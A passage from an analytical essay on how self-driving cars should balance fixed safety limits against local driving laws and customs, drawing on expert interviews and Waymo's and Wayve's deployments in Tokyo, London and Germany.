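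Experts tend to share the worry about excessive caution. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, almost all from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers described a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but a solid double yellow line prohibited overtaking. The passenger was on the way to an important meeting.

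Only one expert, a specialist in law, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the line, because following would hold up traffic, frustrate other drivers and perhaps make the cyclist uncomfortable. The interviewers had asked what would happen next, not what should happen, so these answers don't show how many experts thought each decision was right. The sample was also small, and Suryana and colleagues didn't ask cyclists whether they would rather have a car behind or beside them.

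Experts used safety as an argument for both options. Some wanted the car to avoid a risky maneuver, and others wanted it to avoid disrupting traffic. One expert pointed out that overtaking a very slow cyclist in this situation can be legal in the UK, so local law can also change the answer.

The experts were similarly divided about local customs. One recommended adapting to local habits of yielding. Another argued that a car should follow the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. But the same expert thought the car should cross the double yellow line and should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous, so even one expert's views don't provide a simple rule for when custom should override the law.

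### What companies have done abroad

Companies that take their cars to new countries say they adapt them, but they publish little about how the driving changes. Waymo's preparations in Tokyo are the best-documented case. The Robot Report (2025) wrote in April that drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu would drive Waymo's cars manually in seven central wards. In a Waymo post in March 2026, Ichiro Kawanabe, a Nihon Kotsu director and chairman of the taxi app GO, said these drives were supplying the data needed to adapt the system to Tokyo.

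By September 2026, Waymo's cars were driving themselves in Tokyo under the supervision of Nihon Kotsu staff. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes plans for a driverless service that would gradually grow to around 100 vehicles if the authorities approve it. The post says that the cars have "learned the streets like a local" but gives no measurements of how they merge or yield. It also says Waymo's service is more than 15 times safer than human drivers, without saying which crashes this refers to. Waymo had not yet carried the public without a driver in Tokyo, so the claim is not evidence of how well the cars have adapted there.

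Local taxi drivers are a sensible source of data because they know the city and have professional training. They may come closer to the standard of a careful and competent driver than the average Tokyo driver does. But they work for one company and often stop to pick people up, so their habits may not suit every situation. Waymo also doesn't say in its posts whether anyone in Japan rated the cars' maneuvers.

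The company took a similar approach in London. According to Waymo (2026), local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles there, and engineers then trained the system in a simulated version of the city. In April 2026, the cars began driving themselves with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo planned to start commercial service in September, but Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported on September 15 that the company still had no permit. Waymo also plans to launch in Germany, and AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that it would start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers.

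The British company Wayve was the first to offer self-driving taxi rides to paying passengers in London, through Uber (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars still had human drivers ready to take over (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*), so a smooth ride may partly reflect the human's skill. We would learn much more about how well the car fits in from how often the human intervened, and in which maneuvers.

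These projects show that developers consider local driving data worth paying for, but not that a regional objective works better than a common one. To test that, a company would have to run both versions on the same local roads and compare near misses, forced braking, delays and local ratings.

### Fixed limits with local tuning

A reasonable compromise is to fix safety limits everywhere and let local ratings decide among the maneuvers that meet them. Censi and colleagues arrange their rulebooks similarly, with human safety at the top and locally learned preferences below it. They argue that such a car can adapt without ever reducing safety, even if the local data are malicious. That is true only if the top rules measure danger correctly. If the software wrongly assumes that the driver behind will brake, it may approve a dangerous merge before it considers any local preference.

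The limit should therefore apply to the risk of harm, not to something like the length of a gap. In an invented example, a car pushes into identical gaps in two countries. The other driver fails to make room 1 time in 100 in the first country and 1 time in 10 in the second. If 1 in 1,000 of those failures ends in a collision, the risk is 1 in 100,000 in the first country and 1 in 10,000 in the second. A common limit of 1 in 50,000 would allow the car to push in only in the first country, so the same safety standard would lead to different driving.

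Estimating such risks requires local data on how people react, and ratings can't replace that data. Raters may know that drivers usually make room, but they can't tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 by watching a video. Developers could use recordings and simulation to decide which merges are safe enough, then ask local raters to choose among those.

It is also hard to separate differences in safety from differences in manners. A car that misreads a flash of the headlights as thanks when it was meant as a warning could cause a crash. Waiting politely on a ramp may be dangerous if the cars behind come around a blind bend. A rude merge could anger another driver into following too closely. Almost any custom can affect safety somehow, so a developer who fixed every such custom globally would have almost nothing left to tune by region.

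A more workable test is whether following the local custom measurably increases the risk to anyone, given how people on that road behave. If creeping and waiting carry about the same risk, local raters can choose between them. If creeping is clearly more dangerous to cyclists, their safety should take priority even if most drivers like it. Developers would need to calculate the risk to each group separately. The British draft includes a related principle that self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

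The local average makes a poor safety limit for automated cars. If they only had to be safer than the average local driver, they could be much more dangerous where roads are already deadly. Based on the road deaths per person that Lim and colleagues cite, a car could be about eight times as dangerous in Malaysia as in the UK and still match the local average. This comparison is rough, since people in the two countries may drive different distances.

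The opposite mistake is to demand no risk at all. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts noted that a car that puts zero risk first might never move. A risk limit set for quiet roads could leave a car stuck at the end of a busy ramp with no permitted way to merge. The developer could plan a route that avoids the ramp or keep the car out of that area until it can merge safely. Raising the limit just because local drivers accept more risk would raise the original objection again.
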